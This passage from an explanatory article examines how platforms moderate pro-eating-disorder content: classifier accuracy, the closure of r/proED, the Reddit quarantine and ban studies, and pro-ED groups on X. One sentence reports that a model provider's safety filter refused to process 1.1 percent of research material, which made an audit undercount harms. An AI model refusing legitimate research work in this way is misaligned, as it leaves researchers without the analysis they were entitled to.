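If word lists miss so much, a platform might instead train software on whole posts. In *This Post Will Just Get Taken Down*, Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury (2016) built a text-only classifier to predict which pro-ED posts would disappear from Instagram. *Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning*, a review of its use in eating disorder research, reports that the classifier was 69 percent accurate, so it was wrong about almost a third of the posts.

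Whether a post has disappeared is also a poor measure of whether it was harmful. Its author may have deleted it, and a harmful post that nobody reported stays up. Software trained on such data can learn what moderators tend to overlook as well as what they remove.

A follow-up study of Tumblr shows how much moderation may miss. In *Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content*, Chancellor, Kalantidis and colleagues (2017) collected about 877,000 photo posts under 31 eating-disorder tags. Tumblr replaced each picture it removed with a standard notice, which let the researchers identify 569 removals by staff from one summer, or fewer than one post in 1,500. When they rated 5,960 posts themselves, they judged just over 1,200 to be likely violations. They had picked some of the 5,960 because of their tags, so the true share was lower, but Tumblr was evidently leaving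 up most of what its rules forbade.

Their classifier used both the picture and the tags. It learned what a tag meant from the other tags that appeared with it, so it could group a common respelling with the original without anyone adding it to a list. Its accuracy was 89 percent, compared with 69, but a program that approved everything would have scored 88 percent, because the test contained 4,090 acceptable posts and only 569 removed ones.

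Recall and precision are more informative here. Recall is the share of violations that the software catches, and this classifier caught 85 percent. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and only 52 percent were. Precision also depends on how common violations are. If p is the share of posts that break the rules, r is the recall and f is the share of acceptable posts that the software flags by mistake, then:

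precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The test results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 11 percent of acceptable posts. At that rate, about 66 percent of flags will be correct if a fifth of posts break the rules, but only about 7 percent will be if one post in a hundred does. The researchers reasonably suggested using the classifier to find posts for human moderators to check, since removing everything it flagged could take down far more acceptable posts than harmful ones.

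The software's mistakes suggest that it had partly learned the community's style. It classified a black-and-white photograph of a slim person's midsection as a violation with 99 percent confidence, though the person appeared to be a healthy weight. It failed to flag a colour photograph that Tumblr had removed, which had text encouraging starvation printed across it. It couldn't read text inside an image, and most of the violations it had trained on were black and white.

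Newer models can read that text and also process speech and video. *BigTokDetect* (Chu, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested several on TikTok videos that promote muscle dysmorphia, a preoccupation with not being muscular enough. Sixteen specialists in eating and body image disorders had labelled more than 2,200 videos. The best model identified the correct category 82.9 percent of the time when there were six broad categories, and the best result for 16 narrower categories was 69.0 percent. Models did well on supplement abuse, where videos often name a drug, and worst on videos about bodies and exercise, where they had to distinguish harmful messages from ordinary fitness content.

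The specialists found this hard too. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When Chu and colleagues required an exact match on at least one label, the specialists scored between 0.43 and 0.69 on different batches of videos. After the specialists discussed the difficult cases, their scores rose to between 0.58 and 0.81. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably cases on which two clinicians would disagree.

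Saffari and Pierri had less success with a wider range of harms. Their best model reached a kappa of only 0.42 against the judgements of native speakers, who were graduate students rather than clinicians. With only the caption and a transcript, the same model scored 0.17, so a moderation system that uses text alone would miss most of what people saw in these videos. The model provider's safety filter also refused to process 1.1 percent of the material, which made the audit undercount the most explicit harms.

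All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but that wouldn't fix the way researchers chose the test material. Both the Tumblr team and Chu and colleagues collected posts by searching for tags or keywords, so their results may not hold for the untagged posts that Gerrard found. Shaveet and colleagues propose a collection of videos to address this. People who come across this content would keep the collection up to date, and clinicians would judge whether each video promotes an illness. The team is still building a prototype, so we don't know whether it would help.

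Human reviewers don't always correct the software's mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes two Instagram posts that Meta's systems wrongly flagged. One was a personal recovery story that had been up for more than two years. In the other, a mental health professional explained how to talk considerately about people who look thin. The software flagged one picture in the post, about comments to avoid, and a human reviewer who saw only that picture decided that it encouraged eating disorders. Meta restricted the professional's account for 30 days.

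Both users appealed, and in each case a new reviewer found the post acceptable. Meta then sent the posts for another check, but the pictures wouldn't load in the reviewers' software, and Meta kept the posts down. It restored them only after the Board took up the cases.

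## What happened to users after removals and bans?

Few people get a ruling from the Oversight Board when a platform removes their posts. Most open another account, go elsewhere or stop posting, and researchers know little about how many do each. There is fairly good evidence that communities form again after being shut down and that some members lose things they valued. But as far as we know, nobody has measured whether bans make people more or less ill.

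### Two maps of the French sites

*Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013) mapped French pro-ED sites in March 2010 and again in March 2012, using a crawler, a program that follows links from known pages to find others. The crawler covered blogs, forums and ordinary web pages but worked less well on social networks.

The network hardly changed in size over two years, with 559 sites on the first map and 593 on the second. But only 296 sites appear on both, as 263 had dropped off and 297 new ones had joined.

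The sites formed clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few to sites outside it. The surviving sites had more links than other sites and more often acted as brokers, connecting sites that would otherwise have had no path between them. But they did this mostly inside their own clusters, and by 2012 fewer of them connected one cluster to another.

Casilli and colleagues argued that this would keep health information out. Suppose a charity persuades a blogger to post a warning about the physical dangers of starvation. If the blog has links to several clusters, readers in all of them may see the warning and pass it on. Without such a blog, the charity has to persuade someone in each cluster, where the best-connected bloggers can decline to pass on anything they dislike. Meanwhile, members of each cluster keep exchanging the same messages and pictures.

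This is a reasonable worry, but the study mapped links, not messages. It doesn't show that health information travelled through the middle of the network in 2010, or that anybody tried to send it that way. Members of a tight cluster can still use a search engine or talk to a doctor.

### The toothpaste tube

The study is better known for the phrase "toothpaste tube effect", which Casilli used for the pattern in an earlier blog post about the same maps, *Banning pro-ana websites?* (2012). Casilli wrote that legal pressure had squeezed the middle of the network and pushed the blogs out to the ends. Several large news outlets, including The Economist and Le Monde, covered the post.

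In reply to a reader, Casilli distinguished the toothpaste tube effect from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. He said the Streisand effect spreads material briefly among strangers, while the toothpaste tube effect pushes a group's members closer together and strengthens their common identity.

The post also uses the phrase for users who move from one service to another, which the maps can't show. Its main example is the claim that pro-ED bloggers were leaving Tumblr for Pinterest. As evidence, it quotes a sociology blog whose author had seen thinspiration on Pinterest about a month after Tumblr announced its new rules. Some of the people posting it may well have come from Tumblr, but the blog's author doesn't say so in the quoted passage, and Pinterest was growing quickly anyway.

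The two maps also can't show that censorship separated the clusters. People abandon personal blogs for many reasons, and half of any collection of young people's blogs might disappear in two years. To know whether pro-ED sites were unusual, we would need a similar pair of maps for blogs that nobody was trying to close. Many bloggers were also moving to social networks at the time. If the owners of the sites in the middle moved to Facebook, the crawler would mostly have missed them, and the middle would look empty even without censorship.

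It also isn't clear which censorship the maps are supposed to reflect. The French bill had stalled in 2008, and Tumblr's announcement came only weeks before the second map. Web hosts were closing some sites throughout the period, but the study doesn't give the number or dates of these closures. Casilli and colleagues suggest that bloggers were rearranging their links in anticipation of restrictions. They may be right, but two maps aren't enough to rule out other explanations.

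Part of the difference between survivors and newcomers is also to be expected, because older sites have had longer to collect links, and a crawler that follows links is more likely to find a well-connected site twice. The same is true of the finding that the survivors made no effort to hide and often had openly pro-ED names, because a crawler can't easily find a site that hides well. Casilli had written in the blog post that pro-ED sites were using cryptic language and passwords to stay out of public view, and both observations could be right.

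Casilli was careful about some of this in the post, calling the site counts "crude approximations" and warning that crawling doesn't produce a representative sample. The 2013 article concludes more firmly that censorship is bad for healthcare providers. French deputies went further when they relied on this project, ANAMIA, in 2015. So did *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* (2018), a paper mainly about violent extremism, which says that research has found censorship "further isolates and insulates the eating disorder sufferer." That may be true of some people, but the maps recorded connections between websites and can't be used to judge how isolated anyone was.

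### The closure of r/proED

On 15 November 2018 Reddit closed r/proED, a forum with about 32,000 subscribers, and several related forums. In the notice that replaced r/proED, Reddit said the forum had broken a rule against content that encourages physical harm. Members started a petition the same day, *reddit staff bring back our eating disorder communities* (2018), arguing that many people had recovered thanks to the forums and that Reddit had closed them without taking the time to understand them.

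Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer (2021) report in *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* that new forums appeared almost immediately. Reddit quickly took most of them down, but r/EDAnonymous was still open when they wrote the paper. They think it may have survived because it had stricter rules, including one that stopped members from displaying their height and weight beside their usernames, as many had done on r/proED.

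As far as we know, no peer-reviewed study has measured the effects of closing r/proED. *Eating Disorders Subreddits*, an unpublished exploratory analysis, looked at whether similar posts appeared elsewhere. It compared r/proED with r/EDAnonymous and two other eating-disorder forums, using posts from the three years before and the three years after the closure.

The analysis represented each post as a list of 300 numbers by averaging standard word embeddings, which give similar values to words used in similar ways. On a two-dimensional map of the posts, r/proED was separate from the other forums before the closure. Afterwards the gap disappeared, and r/EDAnonymous had the most overlap with r/proED. A classifier trained on the earlier posts to distinguish r/proED from the other forums misclassified about 12 percent of later r/EDAnonymous posts as r/proED, compared with 8 percent and 4 percent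 for the other two forums.

The 12 percent misclassification rate afterwards is weak evidence of a change, because the program had already misclassified about 13 percent of the earlier posts.

A separate problem with the map is that the analysis treats r/EDAnonymous as an existing forum whose content might have drifted towards r/proED's, whereas Feldhege and colleagues describe it as one of the forums that appeared after the ban. If they are right, the gap may have closed because the later map included a new forum. This would still fit the idea that the community regrouped, since a replacement would resemble the original from the start. Checking whether the same usernames posted in both forums would have been a better test.

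*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) tracked members of two misogynist forums after Reddit closed them, and found that a few dozen more than expected went on to post in a forum for people leaving that movement. We don't know whether any of r/proED's members similarly moved towards recovery.

After r/proED closed, users who wanted to talk about being ill without being urged to get better could not simply switch to r/EatingDisorders, which stayed open. *Profiling Commenters on Mental Health–Related Online Forums* (McCaig, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 10 percent of r/proED's threads mentioned recovery, compared with 50 percent in r/EatingDisorders. This difference probably helps explain why people built replacements so quickly.

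By about 2022, r/EDAnonymous had more than 80,000 members, over twice as many as r/proED had when it closed. Closing the forum had not removed the demand for one. But the higher total doesn't mean the ban doubled the community. Subscriber totals include people who no longer visit, and the successor had three years to grow, including a pandemic in which many people with eating disorders got worse and lost access to in-person support.

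After the closure, former members don't seem to have withdrawn into a cluster isolated from the rest of Reddit, whatever happened to the French blogs. McCaig and colleagues had found that people who commented on Reddit's pro-ED forums also took part in forums about bodies and eating, mental health, and women's lives and appearance. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* later found the site's eating-disorder forums well connected to those about weight loss and bodybuilding. That doesn't mean being so close to weight-loss forums was good for users.

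### What people lost

For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020), Feuston, Taylor and Piper spent two years reading posts by people with eating disorders, first on Instagram and later on Reddit and Tumblr. They also interviewed 20 adults, either with an eating disorder or recovered from one, who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderation. Some belonged to pro-ED groups and others to recovery or diet groups.

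Several interviewees had used their accounts as diaries and kept no other copy. One, whom the researchers call Andrea, used to post her intrusive thoughts. When she began to recover, she could see from her old posts that she was having fewer of these thoughts. Deleting such an account may remove posts that could harm other readers, but it also destroys a record that its owner was using to get better.

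Andrea had also relied on other people's posts on r/proED, including advice on getting through a day when she felt unable to eat, and she lost all of this at once when the subreddit closed. Another former member wrote that they had been trying to recover, didn't know what to do now and felt a strong urge to return to one of their symptoms. Feuston and colleagues present this as a case in which moderation led to dangerous behaviour, but the passage they quote describes only an urge, so it is unclear whether the person acted on it.

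An interviewee called Dani lost her Tumblr blog shortly after an anonymous reader complained about one of her posts. She also lost contact with the few people who used to tell her she wasn't alone, and she said she became depressed because she had nobody to talk to. She appealed but never got an explanation. She later opened another account but mostly read other people's posts, because she worried that if she replied to anyone, someone would find her and get her removed again.

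Moderation also affected people who weren't promoting eating disorders. Grace was trying to regain weight when Instagram removed a photograph of her, apparently because she looked too thin. She said the removal made her feel "unworthy to be seen."

Most people could return fairly easily because platforms did little to stop them from opening new accounts, but rebuilding what they had lost took more work. Sasha created another Instagram account at once, then had to find her followers and communities again. A Tumblr user who had lost more than 800 followers asked people to share the new address. Former members of r/proED organised a survey to persuade Reddit to reopen the forum. Grace was the only interviewee who got an account back, on the condition that she delete the posts that broke the rules and stop posting similar ones.

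Reddit can also "quarantine" a forum, which leaves it open but puts it behind a warning and removes it from search results and general feeds. Morgan, a moderator, had revived a forum, and hundreds of people were joining every few weeks. After Reddit quarantined it, she said, new subscriptions and discussion almost stopped. Members felt that Reddit was watching them and that the next thing they said might bring a full ban. This suggests that a platform can shrink a community considerably without deleting it, but one moderator's account doesn't show where people went instead.

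Feuston and colleagues count self-censorship as another harm, but it also achieved part of what the platforms wanted, since other people would see less pro-eating-disorder material. Christy stopped posting thinspiration because she didn't want to lose her account, although she kept saving it for herself. Sasha's new posts were on the same subject but less intense. Neither woman seems to have become less ill as a result, and another interviewee said an account ban wouldn't make her stop having an eating disorder.

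Fear of another ban also changed how communities ran themselves. Moderators of one successor to r/proED removed tips for losing weight, as critics of the old forum had wanted. They also closely supervised harm reduction, meaning advice that helps people who are still ill avoid some of the physical damage. Christy credited such advice with protecting her from worse injury. Moderators had to separate the two kinds of advice, knowing that letting weight-loss tips through could get the whole forum banned.

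The interviews give a good account of how moderation can harm users, but they can't show how common these harms are. Feuston and colleagues recruited people who had lost something to moderation, partly through an online eating-disorder community. Someone who lost an account, felt relieved and moved on would have been less likely to hear about the study. The researchers also openly sympathize with the banned forums, calling them a form of activism and describing the closure of r/proED as unjust.

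### Were members losing weight?

Feldhege and colleagues studied the same forum before the ban and came to nearly the opposite view of it. Members of r/proED could display their height, current weight and desired weight beside their usernames and change them at any time. The researchers collected this information from 15 August 2017 until 14 November 2018, the day before the ban. They excluded people with only one measurement or implausible figures, which left 1,170 users.

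They fitted a linear growth model, which estimates an average rate of change while letting each person have their own rate. Leaving out those individual differences, it looks like this:

change in weight = a + (b + c × starting weight + d × activity) × weeks

Weight is measured relative to height, and activity is the average number of posts and comments a person wrote each week. Starting weight and activity are both relative to the group average. The estimates of b, c and d were all negative, so the average member lost weight over time, and those who started heavier or posted more lost it faster. The model predicted that members who posted very little would gain some weight.

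Even people who were already dangerously thin tended to lose more weight. Members' stated goal weights also fell on average, though greater activity made no clear difference. Many people therefore lost weight without getting any closer to being satisfied.

Goals also grew more alike. People who started with the lowest goals tended to raise them, while those with higher goals lowered them. Feldhege and colleagues suggest that members were comparing themselves with each other or with the same thinspiration. But extreme first measurements are often followed by less extreme ones, so some of this convergence would probably have happened without the group's influence.

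These results are worrying, but they don't show that the forum caused the weight loss. People may join such a forum when they start trying to lose weight, and post more when they are succeeding or when their illness is more severe. The study had no comparison group of similar non-members. Feldhege and colleagues note that more active members of ordinary weight-loss forums also lose more weight, so a link between activity and weight loss doesn't by itself show that a community is encouraging an illness.

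The sample may also exaggerate the weight loss. Of the 5,372 people who displayed any information, 4,101 had too few measurements to show a change. In a group that admires thinness, people have more reason to update their profile after losing weight than after gaining it. Those who gained weight and didn't update their profile would be missing from the results.

Feldhege and colleagues accept that an observational study can't establish causation, but they write that the results "strongly support" the view that these communities are harmful, and that benefits such as social support "appear negligible" beside the risks. The second claim goes too far, because they measured weight but not support or loneliness. The study still gives Reddit a serious reason for concern. If many members of a forum are losing weight, including some whose lives are already at risk, whether the forum makes it harder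 for them to stop matters more than whether it started the weight loss.

Both groups of researchers could be right about the same people. *Pro‐Ana—Balancing a Digital Safe Space and Indirect Self‐Harming* (2026), which combines 27 studies of members' own accounts, found that members described the communities both as a place where they could be themselves and as a dangerous path. A person can be less lonely while being more ill, and may stay partly for the company.

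It might be possible to keep some of the support while reducing the harm. *Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community may benefit or harm their recovery* (2022) cites research on Facebook in which encouragement from peers was associated with milder eating-disorder symptoms, and comparison with others was associated with more severe ones. The subreddit r/EDAnonymous prohibits displaying weights, which removes an obvious means of comparison while still letting people talk. Feldhege and colleagues doubt that such a rule would prevent members from losing weight, and warn that it hides the loss from moderators and researchers. Their study can't test the rule's effect on weight loss, because it covers only a forum that allowed the displays.

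### Health after a ban

As far as we know, no study has followed the symptoms of people with eating disorders from before a ban to after it. The weight study ends when r/proED closed, so it doesn't show how the closure affected members' weight. If the forum was causing some of its members' weight loss, closing it may have slowed that loss. If it attracted people who were already losing weight, closing it would have taken away their company and changed little else. And if most members moved to a forum where people behaved the same way, we would expect little difference in either case.

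To find out how closing a community affects its users' health, researchers would need to measure the same people's health before and after the closure, and compare them with similar people whose community stayed open. Surveying only the members of a successor forum would miss both those who recovered and those who became too ill to post. Researchers would also need to recruit people before the closure, which is difficult when a platform closes a forum without notice.

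Britain may soon offer a better opportunity to study how losing access to a pro-ED site affects its users. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, has been pressing small websites that specialise in harmful material to keep children out. Ofcom's *Enforcement Bulletin* (2025) reports that by 28 August 2026, seven of the 14 services it was dealing with had responded by blocking all visitors from the United Kingdom. Five of these specialised in graphic violence and two in suicide, and none was devoted to eating disorders. The bulletin does not report what happened to the services' users. If a pro-ED site also blocked UK visitors, it would stay open to members elsewhere, so researchers could compare their health with that of members in Britain.

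## Does stricter moderation leave a platform less harmful?

Stricter moderation probably does make a platform less harmful, at least for people who haven't yet joined a pro-ED community. The evidence comes from comparisons of strictly and loosely moderated platforms, and from studies of what users did after Reddit restricted forums known for misogyny and racism. The Reddit restrictions sharply reduced the number of newcomers and didn't set off the backlash that critics of moderation often predict. The evidence about existing members is more mixed, and it may not apply to people who are ill.

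### Twitter, Reddit and TikTok

For *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, Kristina Lerman and colleagues compared discussions of eating disorders, dieting and body image on three platforms.

| Platform | Sample | Dates | Moderation of pro-ED content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2.6 million tweets | October 2022 to March 2023 | Rules against it, weakly enforced |
| Reddit | 178,272 posts and 218,139 comments from 46 forums | January 2019 to November 2023 | Pro-ED forums closed in 2018, volunteer moderators elsewhere |
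| TikTok | 14,816 videos | December 2016 to April 2023 | Some searches blocked, with offers of help instead |

To find communities on Twitter, they linked users who had retweeted each other and ran a program that sorts users into groups. The program looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, Q:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m)

The sum covers every pair of users, i and j, in the same group. A_ij is the strength of the link between them, k_i and k_j are each user's link totals, and m is the total for the whole network. The subtracted term is the link strength we would expect if users with those totals retweeted at random. Q is therefore high when users retweet their own group much more than chance would predict.

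The program found 402 groups, and GPT-4 summarised a sample of posts from each of the largest. Four of the ten biggest groups promoted eating disorders. Together they included about 15 percent of the users and wrote about 40 percent of the tweets. These shares don't measure how common such tweets were on Twitter as a whole, because the team built its search terms around words already known to promote eating disorders.

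The pro-ED groups mostly retweeted themselves and each other. Their hashtags were closely tied to tags that glorified self-harm and suicide, but also to ordinary dieting tags. USC Viterbi's *How Online Echo Chambers Make Eating Disorders Worse* (2024), a university article about the team's earlier work on Twitter, quotes researcher David Chu as saying that a user is "basically two clicks away" from the harmful material. If both findings are right, pro-ED Twitter was easy to enter, and people inside it rarely retweeted anyone outside it.

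On TikTok, eating-disorder tags more often concerned recovery and appeared alongside tags about body acceptance. On Reddit, the eating-disorder forums were well connected to forums on other subjects. Lerman and colleagues concluded that weaker moderation lets "toxic echo chambers" form.

The word "toxic" is a little misleading here. The team measured toxicity with software that scores text for insults, threats and obscenity, but high scores weren't unique to Twitter's pro-ED groups. Eating-disorder communities on Reddit also scored higher than other communities there. On TikTok, descriptions under evasive tags scored higher than those under ordinary tags, though most were about recovery. Twitter users who attacked the pro-ED groups also scored high, because they swore at them. A tender message encouraging someone to starve might score close to zero.

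The pro-ED groups also showed warmth. The team used language models to estimate the emotions in each post. In eating-disorder communities on both Twitter and Reddit, posts expressed more sadness, fear and anger than posts elsewhere, and the replies expressed more love and joy. The case against Twitter therefore rests on its explicit pro-ED hashtags and the isolation of the groups that used them.

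### Problems with the comparison

Researchers can't collect posts that a platform has already removed, and they can't easily collect posts that it hides from search. The team found its TikTok videos by searching for keywords, so TikTok may have looked more recovery-oriented partly because its search bans hid pro-ED posts from the researchers. When the team searched TikTok for a common pro-ED term, it got an offer of help, while a similar search on Twitter returned posts promoting food restriction. Ordinary users would have seen the same difference. The comparison is evidence of what people could find by searching, but much weaker evidence of what else was on the platform or what its recommendations showed them.

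The claim that Twitter's groups were more isolated than Reddit's is harder to accept. On the Twitter map, each point is a person and each link is a retweet. On the Reddit map, each point is a whole forum, and a link means that someone in one forum mentioned another. A forum whose members talked only to each other would still look well connected if a few of them mentioned other forums, even to warn people away. The team had no map of TikTok's users.

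The data also cover different periods. The Twitter data cover six months just after Elon Musk bought the company, while the TikTok data cover more than six years. All the Reddit posts come from after the closure of r/proED, so the study has no posts from before the ban for comparison.

Displacement could also have produced much of the pattern. If the people most committed to pro-ED content moved to Twitter because Reddit and TikTok kept removing it, Reddit and TikTok would look healthier and Twitter worse, even though the same people were posting the same things. The stricter platforms would have become less harmful for their own users because the problem had moved to a laxer one. The researchers also say they have no evidence that joining these conversations caused or worsened anyone's illness.

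### Pro-ED groups on X

Twitter, renamed X in 2023, is still the clearest example of what can happen when a large platform does little moderation. In 2021, it introduced Communities, a feature for groups with a shared interest. In 2024, The Observer's *How Eating Disorders Proliferate on X* reported on a pro-ED group with more than 150,000 members and seven others with almost 200,000 in total. All had started since Musk's takeover. X's rules prohibited content that encouraged eating disorders, but the company had dismissed thousands of staff, including moderators, and it showed no warning to people who searched for these groups.

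Debbie, a 37-year-old interviewed by The Observer, was first diagnosed with bulimia at 16. She didn't follow any of the accounts involved, but their posts appeared in her feed and kept appearing after she reported the group. She said this put her off social media, which made her sad because she had trouble finding people in a similar situation. Critics often point out that moderation takes support away from people who are ill, and in her case the lack of moderation had the same effect.

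It isn't clear how much of the groups' growth came from weak moderation. NBC News' *Posts encouraging eating disorders recommended to X users* reported that more than 173,000 people had joined the largest group over two years, over 70,000 of them since June 2024. X had announced in May that it would recommend groups in users' timelines. The timing suggests that recommendations contributed a lot, and X could have stopped recommending the groups without deleting any posts. Some of the problem also predates Musk's purchase of the platform. Lerman and colleagues cite an estimate that tweets mentioning self-harm rose by 500 percent between October 2021 and August 2022.

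In September 2024, X suspended the largest group after NBC News asked for comment. Tens of thousands of its members quickly moved to similar groups. X suspended two of those after the reporters wrote again, and the reporters then found seven more, with between 2,000 and 78,000 members each. That still leaves a large part of the 173,000 unaccounted for. Some may have drifted away, and some had probably stopped visiting long before the suspension.

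The groups were still on X in 2026. Eating Disorders Families Australia's *Australian teens find anorexia ‘coaches’ in dangerous groups thriving on X*, which republishes a newspaper investigation from April, describes groups with hundreds of thousands of members. The reporters also found more than 20 active accounts whose owners openly said they were Australians under 16, whom Australian law now bars from the platform.

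By then X had decided to close every group on the site. Engadget's *X is shutting down its Communities feature* (2026) reports that the company complained of spam and low use, and set 30 May as the final date. It offered group chats as a replacement, initially limited to 350 people each. A group of 173,000 would need almost 500 chats. Splitting up should make it harder for strangers to stumble on the community, but it would also make it harder for parents, researchers or X's own moderators to see what members were telling each other.

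### What users told NEDA

Some survey evidence suggests that chats may be no safer. In April 2026, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) surveyed people with eating disorders, their relatives and clinicians. NEDA's *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026) reports that 81 percent of those who mainly used Discord, a service built around group chats, said social media had triggered anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. This group made up only 7 percent of respondents, or fewer than 200 people.

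People who mainly used Reddit reported less harm on most measures, and 27 percent said that other users offered sources of support, the highest share for any platform. This fits the idea that moderation helps. NEDA suggests that Reddit benefits from its volunteer moderators, its emphasis on text and its organisation by topic, but the survey can't separate their effects.

TikTok fits the idea less well, because it blocks many searches, yet its users reported the most harm from content about bodies. Age may explain some of this, since 70 percent of those who mainly used TikTok were teenagers, and teenagers reported more harm than adults on almost every measure. Recommendations, which search bans don't affect, may explain more of it.

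Anyone in the eligible groups could take part, and only 1,164 of the 2,670 respondents finished the survey, so the exact percentages don't mean much. People with bad experiences also had more reason to answer. But some respondents strongly opposed further restrictions. One said that social media had kept them alive and asked others to stop trying to "silence and censor" people who were struggling.

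### Reddit's restrictions on hateful forums

Better evidence about cause and effect comes from Reddit's attempts to deal with hatred, because researchers could follow the same forums and accounts over time.

*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two large forums: r/TheRedPill, which was known for misogyny, and r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump supporters where users often posted racist material. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill in September 2018 and r/The_Donald in June 2019, leaving both open but harder to find.

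The researchers fitted a trend to each forum's activity over the six months before the quarantine and the six months after, and estimated how far the numbers jumped at the date itself. In this kind of model the jump is a coefficient, β, which converts to a percentage like this:

percentage change = 100 × (e^β − 1)

The number of newcomers fell by about 79 percent on r/TheRedPill (β = −1.58) and by 58 percent on r/The_Donald. Labelling the forums as offensive evidently hadn't made them more attractive.

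These figures probably overstate the effect. Chandrasekharan and colleagues made the same calculation for two sets of 100 comparison forums, and newcomers fell there too, by an average of 41 percent in one set and 32 percent in the other. They think the quarantines may have depressed activity in related forums. If the comparison forums were instead declining for unrelated reasons, the quarantines themselves would have reduced newcomers by closer to two-thirds on r/TheRedPill and one-third on r/The_Donald, which is still a large effect for a warning page and the loss of some links.

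Existing members changed much less. Total posting fell by 52 percent in r/TheRedPill but rose slightly in r/The_Donald, and the share of words that were misogynistic or racist didn't fall in either forum. Reddit had told r/TheRedPill's moderators that they could get the quarantine lifted if misogyny fell and stayed down, but this incentive didn't work. Still, with about half as many posts and the same rate of misogyny, r/TheRedPill had about half as much misogyny for readers to come across.

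Bans are harder to evaluate because the forum disappears. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 bans and found less toxicity afterwards. In *Can hate speech be banned online?* (2026), Di Lizia and Shevchenko object that the study included comments from the banned forums. Suppose someone uses ten slurs a week in a forum and ten elsewhere on Reddit. When Reddit bans the forum, their weekly total halves even if their behaviour elsewhere doesn't change.

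Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted only comments outside the banned forums. In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums under a new rule against hateful content but left their members' accounts alone. The two economists reconstructed the list of the 112 largest and identified about 189,000 people who had commented in them early that year. They then compared these people with other users:

effect = (change among banned forums' users) − (change among other users)

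Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected everybody on Reddit, such as a big news story.

After the ban, the affected users' comments contained about 20 percent fewer slurs. Most of the drop remained when the economists compared these users with other people replying to the same post, so the users hadn't simply moved to politer discussions. The heaviest users of the banned forums wrote 5 to 10 percent more comments on the rest of Reddit. Former members replied to each other more for about a week, then at the usual rate, so there is no sign that they rebuilt their networks elsewhere on the site.

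This is the best evidence we have that closing a forum can change how its members behave. However, people who had seldom used the banned forums reduced their use of slurs about as much as people who had spent much of their time there. This is odd, because if the change came from losing contact with other members, the heaviest users should have changed the most. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that any exposure to such a forum may be enough to affect how people talk. They counted slurs from a fixed list, which covers common respellings but would miss newly invented words.

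Some members of banned forums certainly moved elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues report that after Reddit banned an openly racist forum in 2015, many of its members went to r/The_Donald, where they posted more than twice as much as before. In November 2019, a moderator of r/The_Donald asked members to bookmark an outside website, apparently in case of a ban, which came the following June. Members of another banned forum set up their own site, which closed in 2025, according to Di Lizia and Shevchenko. The two researchers couldn't track individuals on other platforms, but they note that Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative to Twitter, gained users when Twitter tightened its moderation and showed no comparable rise after Reddit's ban. Most of those who stayed on Reddit may have been content with what was left.

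### Newcomers and committed members

The two Reddit studies seem to disagree about committed members because they measured different things. The quarantine study looked at how people wrote inside a hateful forum that was still open, and the ban study looked at how people wrote everywhere else once the forum had gone. The same person can be abusive in one forum and fairly civil in another. A quarantine leaves the hateful forum open, so its regulars have little reason to change how they write there.

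Gerrard argues that search bans mainly affect people who haven't yet joined, and the same seems to be true of quarantines. This fits the account of the Reddit moderator whose eating-disorder forum almost stopped growing after it was quarantined.

Deterring newcomers can shrink a community even if existing members don't change. If the number of people joining each month is a, and the fraction of members leaving each month is d, membership settles at a/d. Cutting newcomers by 58 percent therefore eventually cuts membership by 58 percent, provided that people keep leaving at the same rate. For example, suppose a forum has 10,000 active members, with 1,000 joining and 10 percent leaving each month. If the number joining drops to 420, the forum will still have about 7,300 members after six months, on its way to 4,200. A study that stops at six months, as the quarantine study did, would miss much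 of the decline.

Gemma Sharp, a clinical psychologist, told NBC News that pro-ED content reassures people with mild symptoms that others are doing the same thing. If joining a pro-ED community would make some of them seriously ill, keeping them out might prevent more harm than anything a platform could do for existing members.

But some newcomers to a forum have already been ill for years. Debbie had lived with an eating disorder for two decades when X showed her the group. Others join because they have nobody to talk to about a long illness, and a measure that keeps out curious teenagers will keep them out too. We can't tell from the Reddit studies how many newcomers would be in each position.

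### Why hateful forums may be a poor guide

When a user of a hateful forum stops using slurs, the people they were insulting benefit at once, even if the user's views haven't changed. Pro-ED posts can also harm other readers, so those readers may benefit when someone stops posting them. But the person posting is often in danger too, and may go on starving themselves without mentioning it. Counting pro-ED words before and after a ban could therefore make the ban look very successful even if the users were getting worse.

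Di Lizia and Shevchenko favour the explanation that people pick up habits of speech from those around them, but this may apply only partly to an illness. Leaving a pro-ED forum might well reduce the pressure to compare bodies or compete, though it won't treat the anxiety or the fear of gaining weight that the person brought to the forum. They also may not end up in better company. Reddit's eating-disorder forums are close to its weight-loss forums, so a displaced member could easily find a different kind of encouragement to lose weight, which moderators have no reason to remove.

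The hate studies may also understate what moderation could do here. Members of political forums often believe in what they post and resent being silenced, but many people in pro-ED communities are ambivalent about their illness, and some might be relieved to lose a place they found hard to leave. No study has tested this.

A platform that closes a racist forum can reasonably treat its members as wrongdoers, but Beat, a British eating-disorder charity, says that most people who post about eating disorders are unwell and must never be punished for their posts. Beat still wants platforms to find and remove dangerous content as soon as possible. In 2020, Reddit closed forums without banning their members, which comes closer to Beat's position than suspending accounts does. Members who lose a diary or the only people they talk to may still feel punished.

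## How does a model's refusal differ from a hashtag ban?

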